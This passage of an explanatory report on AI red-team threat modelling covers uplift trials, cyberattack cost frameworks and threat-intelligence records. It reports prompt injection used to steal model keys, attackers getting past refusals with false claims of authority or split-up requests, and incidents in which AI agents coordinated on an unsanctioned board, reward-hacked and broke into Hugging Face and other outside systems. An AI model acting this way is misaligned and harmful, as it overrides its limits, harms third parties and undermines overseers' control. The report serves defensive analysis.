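A more direct way to measure uplift is to give one group an AI system, give another only the tools they would otherwise use, and compare how far each group gets. Most published trials of this kind concern biology, where developers worry that models could help novices make weapons.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between using language models and using the internet alone. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task under one of these conditions. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with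 models also outperformed experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no models.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, to work in a laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of the time. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks at the core of this process, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

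The models may still have helped. Among people with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through most of the intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that they made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

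The two studies used models of roughly the same generation, so stronger models can't explain much of the gap between their results. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier step toward harm, whether a novice can get a correct answer. Hong and colleagues tested whether the novice can then do the lab work, which takes steady hands and the ability to recognize healthy cells. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot study too small for firm conclusions, calls uplift in laboratory work "real uplift" to distinguish it from uplift in knowledge. If most people fail at the lab work, answers can improve fourfold with little or no change in finished work.

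Amazon's study found a similar gap in written plans. Gupta and colleagues asked non-experts to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each participant played an attacker based on a real type, with a life history and a motive. Some used a model from the start, some had only a search engine, and some planned without the model and then used it to revise their plan. Experts then scored the steps for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing which group a plan came from. Some of the model's help was as good as an expert teacher's instructions, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. In the other three areas, expert-quality answers would therefore have been a poor guide to how much the model added.

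These results have important limits. Amazon's participants never tried to carry out their plans. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they warn against treating their result as a worst case. Their models also date from mid-2025, so applying the 5.2 per cent figure to a current system assumes that 18 months of progress made no difference.

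### Where AI lowers an attacker's costs

Cyberattacks also consist of several steps, and AI may change how much each one costs an attacker. Google DeepMind's framework, which Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, looks for the steps where this matters most. It divides an attack into seven stages:

1. finding out about the target
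2. preparing the tools
3. delivering them
4. exploiting a weakness
5. installing something that lasts
6. controlling it from outside
7. doing what the attacker came to do

Rodriguez and colleagues began with a "basket" of typical attacks, like the basket of goods economists use to track inflation. They chose seven types of attack, including phishing and malware, based on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and Google's records of other break-ins. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, money or skill, by studying timelines of past attacks and asking experts to estimate how demanding each stage is relative to the others. Their tests target these bottlenecks and are meant to produce a "cost differential score" for each model, based on measures such as how long a task takes with and without AI.

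Bottlenecks matter because help at an easy stage saves an attacker little time. If an attacker needs ten days to find a weakness in a company's software and an hour to write a convincing email, a model that halves the writing time saves 30 minutes, while one that halves the search time saves five days. A test that only checked whether the model would write a phishing email would not measure any help with the search, where most of the time could be saved.

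To try out the framework, the researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges that weren't public. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. Its success rate was highest for avoiding detection (40 per cent) and lowest for exploiting weaknesses (about 6 per cent). Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough abilities, and that existing tests paid too little attention to stages such as evasion.

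The conclusion about Gemini 2.0 Flash is now mainly of historical interest. Oathout and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute figures showing that models completed 9 per cent of its apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50 per cent two years later. The method is less dated. Its weakest part is the step from test results to costs, because the researchers mostly measured whether the model could solve a challenge, which doesn't directly show how much money or time it would save a criminal. They acknowledge that the costs of each stage are subjective and depend on context. Still, unlike an attack success rate, the framework requires a team to specify which stage a model would make cheaper and compared with what.

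### Why success rates are still useful

Success rates are far removed from harm, but they are still useful because uplift trials are slow and expensive. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks and 153 people to compare two conditions, and OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before the trial ended. For HarmBench, by contrast, Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models. A developer can repeat a test like that every time it changes a model.

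Rates are particularly useful for tracking a single safeguard. If the email assistant leaks data in response to 30 of 200 malicious emails before a change and six of the same 200 afterwards, the change probably helped against emails of that kind. The company can learn this without knowing how much damage a leak would do, but it has to keep the judge, the settings and the number of attempts the same. The length of the answers also matters. Mazeika and colleagues found that letting models write longer or shorter answers could change a success rate by up to 30 per cent under older ways of scoring.

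There is also a good argument for counting failed attempts at a forbidden task. If a model tries to write malware but gets the code wrong, its safeguard has still failed. A more capable model with the same safeguard may later write code that runs, and a test that counted only working malware would have missed the problem in the earlier model. HarmBench, for example, counts an answer to a copyright request only if it contains the protected text. Success rates on these requests rose for the largest models, probably because the smaller ones couldn't reproduce the text.

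A developer can use success rates to check its safeguards from week to week and save uplift studies for the few harms that would affect a release decision. None of this supports using the rate as a measure of danger, or the competition over small gains that Rando criticises.

### Harm that is too rare or too diffuse for a trial

Some harms are hard to measure by any of these methods. When Hong and colleagues planned their trial, they assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the group with models would complete the core tasks. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

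The rarer the harm, the more participants a trial needs to detect an increase in it. By a standard formula, a trial needs about 430 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success from 5 to 10 per cent. To detect a rise from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, it needs about 23,500 in each group, and training 47,000 novices in virology is impractical. Yet a rise of one in 1,000 could matter enormously if a single success would kill many people, so a finding of "no significant uplift" in a small trial can't rule out a dangerous increase. Measuring progress through the intermediate steps helps, because more people reach them, but the team then has to judge how much completing an extra step adds to the risk.

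Other harms are spread thinly over many people and can't be traced to a single event. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an AI system's immediate outputs, such as an inaccurate or toxic answer, from its second-order effects, such as changes in how people behave or work. Benchmarks mostly test single questions and answers, so they can detect problems in immediate outputs but are badly suited to measuring effects that depend on what people do with an answer over months. For example, a chatbot that flatters a vulnerable user might harm them without ever producing a sentence that a judge would flag.

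Schwartz and colleagues propose supplementing red-teaming with field tests, in which evaluators observe people using a system in its ordinary setting. Red teams would identify possible failures, and field tests would measure how common they are in regular use. Their position paper reports no results from such a programme. To measure uplift, a field test would also need a comparison group, because some vulnerable users of a chatbot would have got worse without it. A company could introduce an email assistant in half of its offices first and compare how many files each half sends to the wrong person. Finding out what people would have done without a chatbot is much harder when millions already use it.

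## What records of real attacks show

Experiments can show what people are able to do with an AI system, but not who is trying to do it or why. A red team has to learn that from threat intelligence, and AI developers and security companies now publish a good deal of it. Most of it describes attackers who use AI as a tool, for example to write malicious software. Much less of it covers attackers who target AI systems themselves, like the outsider in the email example.

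### Who sees what

Investigators see different parts of an attack, depending on where they work.

| Source | What its investigators can see | What they can add to a threat model | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers, such as Anthropic | Requests to their own models and details of the accounts that sent them | The attacker's aims and methods | Other companies' models, and much of what happens after the attacker closes the chatbot |
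| Incident responders, such as Google's Mandiant unit | Networks that somebody has broken into | The route, the weakness and the harm | Victims who never noticed or never asked for help |
| Researchers who obtain attackers' files, such as Cisco's Talos group | What an attacker typed, whichever model it went to | The attacker's skill and reaction to refusals | Attackers who clean up after themselves |
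| Public collections, such as the AI Incident Database and MITRE ATLAS | Accounts that somebody has already published | Examples of weaknesses and harms | Everything that stayed private |

Google is in two of these positions because it runs the Gemini models and investigates break-ins. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report from its Threat Intelligence Group, drew on Mandiant's investigations, Gemini and the group's own research.

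Investigators find cases of misuse in several ways. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a case that began when an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus more harmful. Investigators traced the request to a platform that was secretly giving dozens of life scientists access to Claude, Anthropic's model, from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Another case began with a tip from outside researchers who study the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation.

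Identifying who is responsible is harder. Anthropic's investigators combine account details, shared internet infrastructure, the language of the requests and whatever users reveal about themselves. One user disclosed that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. In another case, the investigators had only medium confidence that the activity came from a government contractor rather than a government office. Attackers also steal other customers' access keys, so their activity at first appears to come from the keys' owners.

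A red team often doesn't need the attacker's name. To test the email assistant, it needs to know that somebody steals customer lists for money and how that person usually gets in. A wrong name matters more if it leads the team to assume the wrong motive, for instance by mistaking a thief for a spy who would never try to sell the list.

### Misuse that Anthropic detected

The broadest figures come from an earlier Anthropic study of 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that the most common use of AI was making offensive tools such as malware, which 67.3 per cent of the accounts did.

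That is about 560 accounts, but not necessarily 560 attackers. In one case from the September report, 16 accounts belonged to two linked units. The percentage also covers only the people Anthropic caught, so writing malware may be the most common misuse, or it may be easier to recognise than a request for help understanding a stolen database.

The September report describes cases in detail instead of giving a count. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). Anthropic says the cases are the most notable and novel ones it found and "aren't typical misuse". It gives many of the actors a number with the prefix GTG, for "Generative Threat Group".

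Three of the cases show how differently such operations can end.

GTG-20006 was a Russian-speaking espionage operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. Its operators sought information about Ukraine, European governments and military drones. They targeted more than 20 organisations, took email from at least eight and stole the design software for a drone's vision system. They used AI at every stage, including to rework their malware whenever security products began to detect it.

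GTG-54002 was a French advertising agency that sold political influence. It used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on them. Most of the articles drew little visible response from real people. Anthropic put the operation in category two of six on a scale researchers use to measure how far such campaigns spread.

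GTG-87001, a group in northern Yemen, used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, since within hours members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

A test that counted successful prompts would have recorded all three as failures of Claude's safeguards, but only the espionage operation clearly achieved what its operators wanted. The influence campaign had no readers, even though its operators could produce as many articles as they wanted. Across its influence cases, Anthropic found that material reached the widest real audiences when state media, such as radio and television stations, distributed it. A threat model for influence operations should therefore specify how the attacker will reach an audience, since that seems to have been harder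 than writing the text.

### How Anthropic judges uplift

Anthropic judges uplift by an operation's speed, scale and depth. One group went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A lone activist attacked 42 organisations linked to European politics and got inside at least 14. Anthropic says campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

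This comparison is based on what experienced investigators think attackers could do before, with no control group. They may well be right, but nobody can rerun the activist's campaign without Claude. Some of the 14 organisations may have had such weak security that one patient person with older tools could also have got in. The comparison also leaves out other companies' models, which the activist could perhaps have used instead.

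The estimates are more convincing where Anthropic says that Claude added little. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu viruses that might adapt to mammals. Filters had blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used older, weaker ones. Anthropic judged their help mostly clerical, which is consistent with its earlier tests of those models. But this judgement also reflects well on Anthropic's safeguards, and only Anthropic has the thousands of messages it is based on.

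Anthropic's account of the attackers' methods is useful regardless of how much AI helped them. Anthropic found that the attacks relied on familiar methods: stolen credentials, phishing and unpatched software. Some attackers found previously unknown flaws, but these were of well-known kinds. This directly supports Sinha and colleagues' argument that attackers take the easiest way in. AI seems to have made familiar attacks easier more than it has made new kinds possible.

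### From September to November at Google

The best-known case in Google's September *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* is a financially motivated attacker who used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large-scale credential theft in less than six hours, as CyberInsider reported. SecurityBrief US describes an intrusion in which the attacker got into a company's cloud account and set it up to run unauthorised AI workloads. Few threat models for an AI product would include an attacker who wants the company's computing power rather than its data.

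John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said it was now safe to assume that all threat actors used AI in some way, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. This is an expert's working assumption, not a count. It is reasonable for planning, but a red team can't use it to determine whether AI helps a particular attacker with anything beyond minor tasks such as correcting spelling.

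Google's November *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* went further. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reported that the attackers' system worked without a human at any stage of the intrusion. The system analysed newly published security fixes to identify the flaws behind them, then attacked. Data on a server the attackers used suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. Google attributed the attack to Russian speakers because the code contained Russian-language comments, but it did not name a group or a state. Such comments are fairly weak evidence because anybody can copy or fake them.

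Otto describes the earlier trackers as mostly about AI speeding up work that people still directed. The change from September was probably smaller than this suggests, since CyberInsider's account of the September report already includes agents that scanned targets and collected credentials on their own. In November, Google reported that AI had also found the weakness and written the attack without supervision.

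A year earlier, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* had announced a similar first, an attack that AI largely carried out without human intervention, against targets that people had chosen. The two claims are compatible if "largely" and "fully" mean different things. Even in Google's case, somebody built the system and presumably decided its purpose. A threat model for such an attack still needs a person with a goal, but it can no longer assume that this person must be present during the attack or has time for only a few victims.

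Google also counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI could explain this rise, but better detection would also raise the count, and the count doesn't show how anyone found the flaws. Google's other figures show why counting attempts can mislead. After the developers of PHP, a common web programming language, fixed two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most of them didn't work.

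### What attackers typed

Anthropic and Google mostly see attackers from the outside, but Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, describes what Talos learned from the attackers' own computers. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini keep a log of what the user asks, and some attackers left these logs where Talos could collect them. Talos calls the collection "a significant corpus" and sorted the activity into writing malicious software, running criminal operations on a larger scale, and looking for software vulnerabilities.

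Most of the time, the attacker claimed to have permission and the model complied. The researchers found no sophisticated methods of bypassing the models' safeguards. One attacker switched to an uncensored model after a refusal, and that model carried out the request. In another case, a model objected to helping someone who was flooding websites with traffic, but only after it had built the tool.

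These observations bear on the dispute about jailbreak research, because if a plain lie usually works, a slightly better algorithm for finding strange suffixes makes little difference to the attackers Talos observed. A red team that imitates them should begin with a false claim of authority, which takes seconds to write. The uncensored model also confirms that some attackers have the alternative that Oathout and colleagues had in mind. Anthropic found the same habit among the life scientists, whose platform sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

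However, attackers who succeed with simple methods have no reason to reveal what else they could do. Anthropic's report describes rival AI developers who wanted Claude's private reasoning for training. They began with plain instructions and moved to more elaborate techniques as Anthropic improved its defences. One developer tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. The vast majority failed, but the developer then used the few that worked in a much larger campaign. As Nasr, Carlini and colleagues would have predicted, an attack success rate close to zero would have given little assurance against this attacker.

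Real attackers also split up their work, a tactic Wang and colleagues had urged testers to imitate. The groups that used Claude for weapons software divided their projects among many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole project. Claude refused an Iranian user's direct requests for help with plainly malicious software nine times out of ten, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into small, innocent-looking pieces.

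It is not always clear who counts as an attacker in Talos's categories. Looking for vulnerabilities is legal and useful when a company has invited it, and many companies pay rewards for it. A log may not show whether the user is an invited researcher or a criminal. Some people may be both, because one criminal in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from companies they had broken into and extorted.

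### How much skill attackers still need

Anthropic and Talos appear to disagree about how much an attacker's skill matters. Anthropic says that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. Talos found that skill largely determined what people achieved with AI. Novices produced malicious programs that technically worked but did little, and they couldn't improve them, while experts built far more capable ones.

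The two samples would give different impressions even if they came from the same population. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, which would probably exclude a novice whose program barely worked. Talos could study only people who had left their logs accessible, so its sample may overrepresent careless beginners.

Anthropic's cases also contain more expertise than the heading suggests. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were computing students, one of whom was applying for a job in offensive security. The weapons developers were already experts on their hardware. In these cases, AI mainly replaced the rest of the team. The evidence seems to support the narrower conclusion that one capable person can now do the work of several. A threat actor's profile should therefore still state their skill level, but a red team shouldn't rule out a large campaign just because the attacker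 works alone.

### Attackers who target AI systems

Until recently, there was little public evidence of criminals or spies attacking AI products. In February 2026, Google (2026) said it had not seen advanced persistent threats (skilled, long-running groups that often work for states) directly attack frontier models or generative AI products. It had, however, seen private companies frequently try to copy its models.

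Copying is also the best-documented attack on AI in Anthropic's report, at least by volume. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly three million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or about 860 a day per account. A per-account query limit would do little to stop an attacker with thousands of accounts. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so it has an interest in accusing them. It explains how the accounts behaved and what the traffic contained, but outsiders can't inspect the accounts.

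Other attackers want access to AI that somebody else pays for. Criminals who steal a company's access keys can sell them or use them for further attacks, which the provider will at first blame on the company. The lone activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Stolen keys could also reduce the cost of the tuned hidden instruction, which was $500 with automation in the earlier example, because the thief wouldn't pay any part of that charged for using a model.

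Real attackers have also used prompt injection. The clearest case involves GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology companies. The attacker placed malicious instructions in a system that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations, and the system exposed its credentials, including keys to several developers' models. The attacker then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, seeking access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach that model failed.

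Anthropic adds that several other attackers used prompt injection to steal keys from services built on LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to different AI models. It also lists injections against OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run for themselves, among opportunistic criminals' methods. Such an agent is probably the closest thing in the report to the company's email assistant.

For the outsider who wants a customer list, these records contain plenty of evidence for the goal but less for the hidden instruction. Anthropic describes criminals connected with ShinyHunters, a group known for large data thefts, who went straight for customer data and then demanded money to keep it private. Most of their break-ins started with stolen credentials. The evidence for the hidden instruction is stronger than it was a year ago, but the detailed cases involve AI companies' own systems and the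 theft of keys. A red team with only these records would have good reason to test the login page first and the hidden instruction soon afterwards.

There may be few known cases partly because of how investigators find them. Anthropic could follow GTG-50020 because the attacker was using Claude. It would not have seen an attacker who wrote the malicious instructions by hand and sent them to a product built on another company's model. The victim might not notice either, because an assistant that obeys a hidden instruction is using its permissions as it normally does.

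In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Biasini notes that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the safeguards for the test. No human attacker was behind the breach, so a threat model for it would have to name the AI agents as the actor and describe what the evaluation rewarded.

### Public collections of cases

A red team without its own investigators can use public collections. The AI Incident Database gathers reports of harm involving AI, many from the press. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue also contains case studies.

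In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) checked how real such cases were. They took most of their examples from ATLAS and added some well-known papers that claimed to be practical. To count as real, an attack had to happen outside academic research, against the victim's wishes and with malicious intent. They also asked whether the attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal, and whether the attack would have achieved it. They ended up with eight cases.

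| Case | Who carried it out | What limits it as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Getting malware past an antivirus product | Outsiders who reported the flaw | No confirmed criminal use |
| Copying a machine-translation model | Academics | Covered one pair of languages out of thousands |
| Finding a facial recognition company's data and code | Outsiders who reported the leak | The cause was a badly configured web service |
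| Defeating face recognition with a printed patch on a hat | Academics | The patch itself would attract attention |
| Getting spam past a commercial filter | Outsiders who reported the flaw | Other parts of the filter still worked |
| Defrauding a Chinese tax office with faked faces | Criminals, who took $77 million | A stronger identity check would have made it much harder |
| Copying Google's search results | Microsoft, according to Google; Microsoft denied it | Neither side needed machine learning |
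| Fooling a voice-recognition system | Academics | Apparently needed a known room and a fixed distance |

Academics or people reporting a flaw carried out six of the eight attacks. Only the tax fraud was clearly a crime with a victim. Raff and colleagues judged that in four cases, including the hat and the spam filter, the attack would not have given a real attacker what they wanted.

The finding is a good reason to read a case study before building a threat model on it, but six out of eight is not the rate for ATLAS as a whole. Raff and colleagues added prominent academic papers, which made academic cases more likely to appear, and left out attacks that people carried out entirely by hand. That excluded Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to write racist posts in 2016, which is one of the best-known examples of ordinary people attacking an AI system and required no technical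 skill. Their review is therefore better evidence about attacks that use machine learning than about all attacks on AI, and it predates the key thefts and prompt injections of 2026.

The cases that researchers staged still have some value, because reporting a flaw in a commercial product shows that the weakness exists and that an outsider can reach it. It doesn't show that anyone else would try to exploit it. In Microsoft's ontology, such a case can fill in the System and the Weakness, but the red team has to find the Actor elsewhere.

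Collections can also make one piece of evidence look like several. An entry in the AI Incident Database about AI-run espionage is a news story that retells Anthropic's November 2025 report. Someone who found the report, the story and the database entry might think three sources agreed, but all three depend on the same investigators and private logs.

### What gets into the record

An AI developer's records are incomplete even for its own service. Anthropic agrees not to keep some business customers' conversations, and the life scientists' platform used such an agreement to hide what the scientists were asking. Other actors ran models on their own computers. For example, a consultant in Mali used Claude to help design a mass surveillance system for the country's intelligence service. Banning the consultant stopped the design work but didn't affect the finished system, which ran on local models.

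Detection also distorts the picture of who the attackers are. Nobody knows the real detection rates, but suppose that 1,000 people misuse a chatbot, 900 clumsily and 100 carefully, and that the provider catches and bans 80 per cent of the clumsy ones and 10 per cent of the careful ones. It would ban 720 clumsy users and ten careful ones. Careful attackers would make up 10 per cent of the total but only 1.4 per cent of the bans, so people who read the ban statistics would worry too little about them. If the provider then published its ten most striking cases, most might involve careful attackers, and readers could come to worry about them too much.

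Alongside its five published biological cases, Anthropic gives one figure that is closer to a survey. It examined 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses. The five cases alone would give a much more alarming impression of what these institutions do with Claude, even though Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in those cases intended any harm.

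The companies that publish these reports also have products to sell. On the day of its November report, Google published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes its AI security product as an answer to autonomous attacks. Anthropic reports that, apart from one case of distillation, it found no misuse of its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Their stronger safeguards may explain this, but some of these models were also available to fewer people, and misuse of them may be harder to spot. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic was again making claims that nobody could verify.

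That complaint is partly fair, because outsiders can't read the conversations and have to trust Anthropic about what an attacker intended. But they can check some of Anthropic's other claims. Anthropic published internet addresses and other technical traces that defenders can compare with their own records. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft described the method that GTG-20006 used to reach hotel guests. Google and Anthropic both saw attackers using PentAGI, a freely available program for running AI agents in security tests.

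Commercial interest doesn't always favour exaggeration, either. A developer might prefer to hide that criminals use its product, and some of what Anthropic disclosed is embarrassing. A Chinese company used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, even when users mentioned serious illness. The deception wasn't visible within a single conversation, so testing individual prompts would probably have missed it.

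Admissions like this deserve more trust than a company's claims that its newest safeguards are working. A red team can also rely more on an attack method that two companies have observed separately than on one company's estimate of how much its model helped the attacker.

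## Threats that have not yet been seen

The main objection to building threat models on threat intelligence is that it covers attacks that have already happened and been noticed, so it reveals little about new, rare or catastrophic threats. For example, Sinha and colleagues, who recommend intelligence-based profiles, wrote in 2025 that misaligned AI systems, those that act against their developers' intentions, seemed to pose "very little risk", though they added that this could change as agents became more capable. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. A red team that searched the public record a month earlier would probably have found no comparable case.

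### Why an empty record is weak evidence

Sometimes a threat is missing from the record because nobody has looked for it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that the company began only after OpenAI disclosed its break-in. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations, starting in April. Anthropic had thought the tests had no internet connection, but a configuration error had left them connected. It reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the unauthorised access.

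Even this review missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August in transcripts it had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. The search is much better evidence than the lack of reported incidents before July, because Anthropic was looking for incidents and its method found all four known ones again. But it covers only one company and would miss harm that a model did without internet access.

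Capabilities also change faster than records build up. According to OpenAI's technical report on the break-in, an internal research model that the company never meant to release was mainly responsible. Outsiders had no record of how that model behaved, and developers have no such record when they test a new model.

Even a complete record of past incidents may not help much in estimating the risk of rare catastrophes. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 general forecasters, about human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models gained certain abilities. The chance of five years without such an epidemic would be 98.5 per cent at the lower risk and 92.7 per cent at the higher one, so a clean record would barely help anyone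 tell the two apart, although one risk is five times the other. If the higher figure is right, waiting for an epidemic to confirm it could mean 100,000 deaths.

A lack of recorded incidents is evidence against some threats. If criminals were using email assistants to delete whole mailboxes, for example, the victims would notice. When an attack is cheap, profitable and obvious, and many people have had years to try it, its absence suggests that something is stopping them.

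### Future risks and present harm

Other critics think future risks already get too much attention. Sinha and colleagues cite a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which called for less talk of a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks, and a similar essay by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna. In red-teaming, the objection is partly about budget, because a week spent on an imagined epidemic leaves less time to test the login page. The criticism is fair for a company testing an email assistant, which has no obvious connection with epidemics. It is less convincing for the developer of a leading model, since few other organisations can test that model before release.

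Present and future risks can also have the same cause. OpenAI attributes the break-in partly to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task. It says all current frontier models do this. A team that studied ordinary cheating by models on tests would have been working on both a present problem and one cause of a new kind of attack.

Sinha and colleagues say that even a speculative threat model has to be comprehensive and grounded in reality, and that the test has to follow it accurately. "An agent with an impossible task tries to change its score, using the access it has during the test" might qualify, because a team could build that situation and see what happens, whereas "a rogue AI attacks the company" wouldn't. Grounding is the difficult condition, because a threat that has not yet been seen has to be grounded in something other than past cases.

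Some AI developers already work this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company that starts from catastrophic outcomes and develops scenarios for each, with state and non-state attackers of high and low skill. The company doesn't publish the detailed steps, partly for security reasons, so outsiders can't judge how specific its threat models are.

Defenders of worst-case research often see it as early warning, much as researchers use worst-case attackers to test whether a defence will last. One investigator of the Hugging Face break-in, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the break-in "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. Nobody can know how many warnings there will be, but if there could be few, developers have to test for the severe version of a threat before anyone has seen it.

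### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit software flaws, with some of their safeguards switched off. The evaluation organisation METR later sent investigators, one from Redwood Research, to examine what the agents did and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but expected it to help the group cheat.

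This evaluation's threat model would have needed to define the Actor as a group of hundreds of cooperating agents, each trying to get a passing score. OpenAI designed its controls to prevent uncontrolled network activity and contact with forbidden destinations, based on its "understanding of the threat at the time". Those aims would suit an agent acting alone, but they don't address a group in which hundreds of agents can immediately use what one of them discovers.

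The target depends partly on what the agents wanted. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained their answers. On either account, the threat model would have had to include anyone who might hold information about the test, even outside companies that had never agreed to take part. It would also have needed to include OpenAI's own research systems, which the agents attacked too.

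METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they call often unreliable. They also didn't examine whether the agents behind the break-in would have done something worse in other circumstances, which The Decoder reports METR wants full investigations of such incidents to cover. The break-in is therefore good evidence about the Actor and the target, but it doesn't show how bad the Impact could get.

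Some evidence of the threat existed before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to this, and OpenAI's report gives the dates. Agents began leaving each other messages in May. On June 27, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and resumed testing two days later, but the leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet understand why the agents' messages mattered.

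A system's own usage records partly answer the objection that threat intelligence looks backward, because they can be from the same day, while published reports may be months old. The warnings in the OpenAI/HuggingFace incident were probably harder to recognise at the time than they are now. In *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident*, the threat-modelling firm Shostack + Associates blames the huge volume of test data for overwhelming people's judgement.

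Other testers soon had cases to add to Anthropic's four. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that it hadn't anticipated its own incidents in its pre-release tests. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its scope and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

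Anthropic has since turned a surprise into a test that it can repeat on every new model. In this test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on real systems.

### AI agents as insiders

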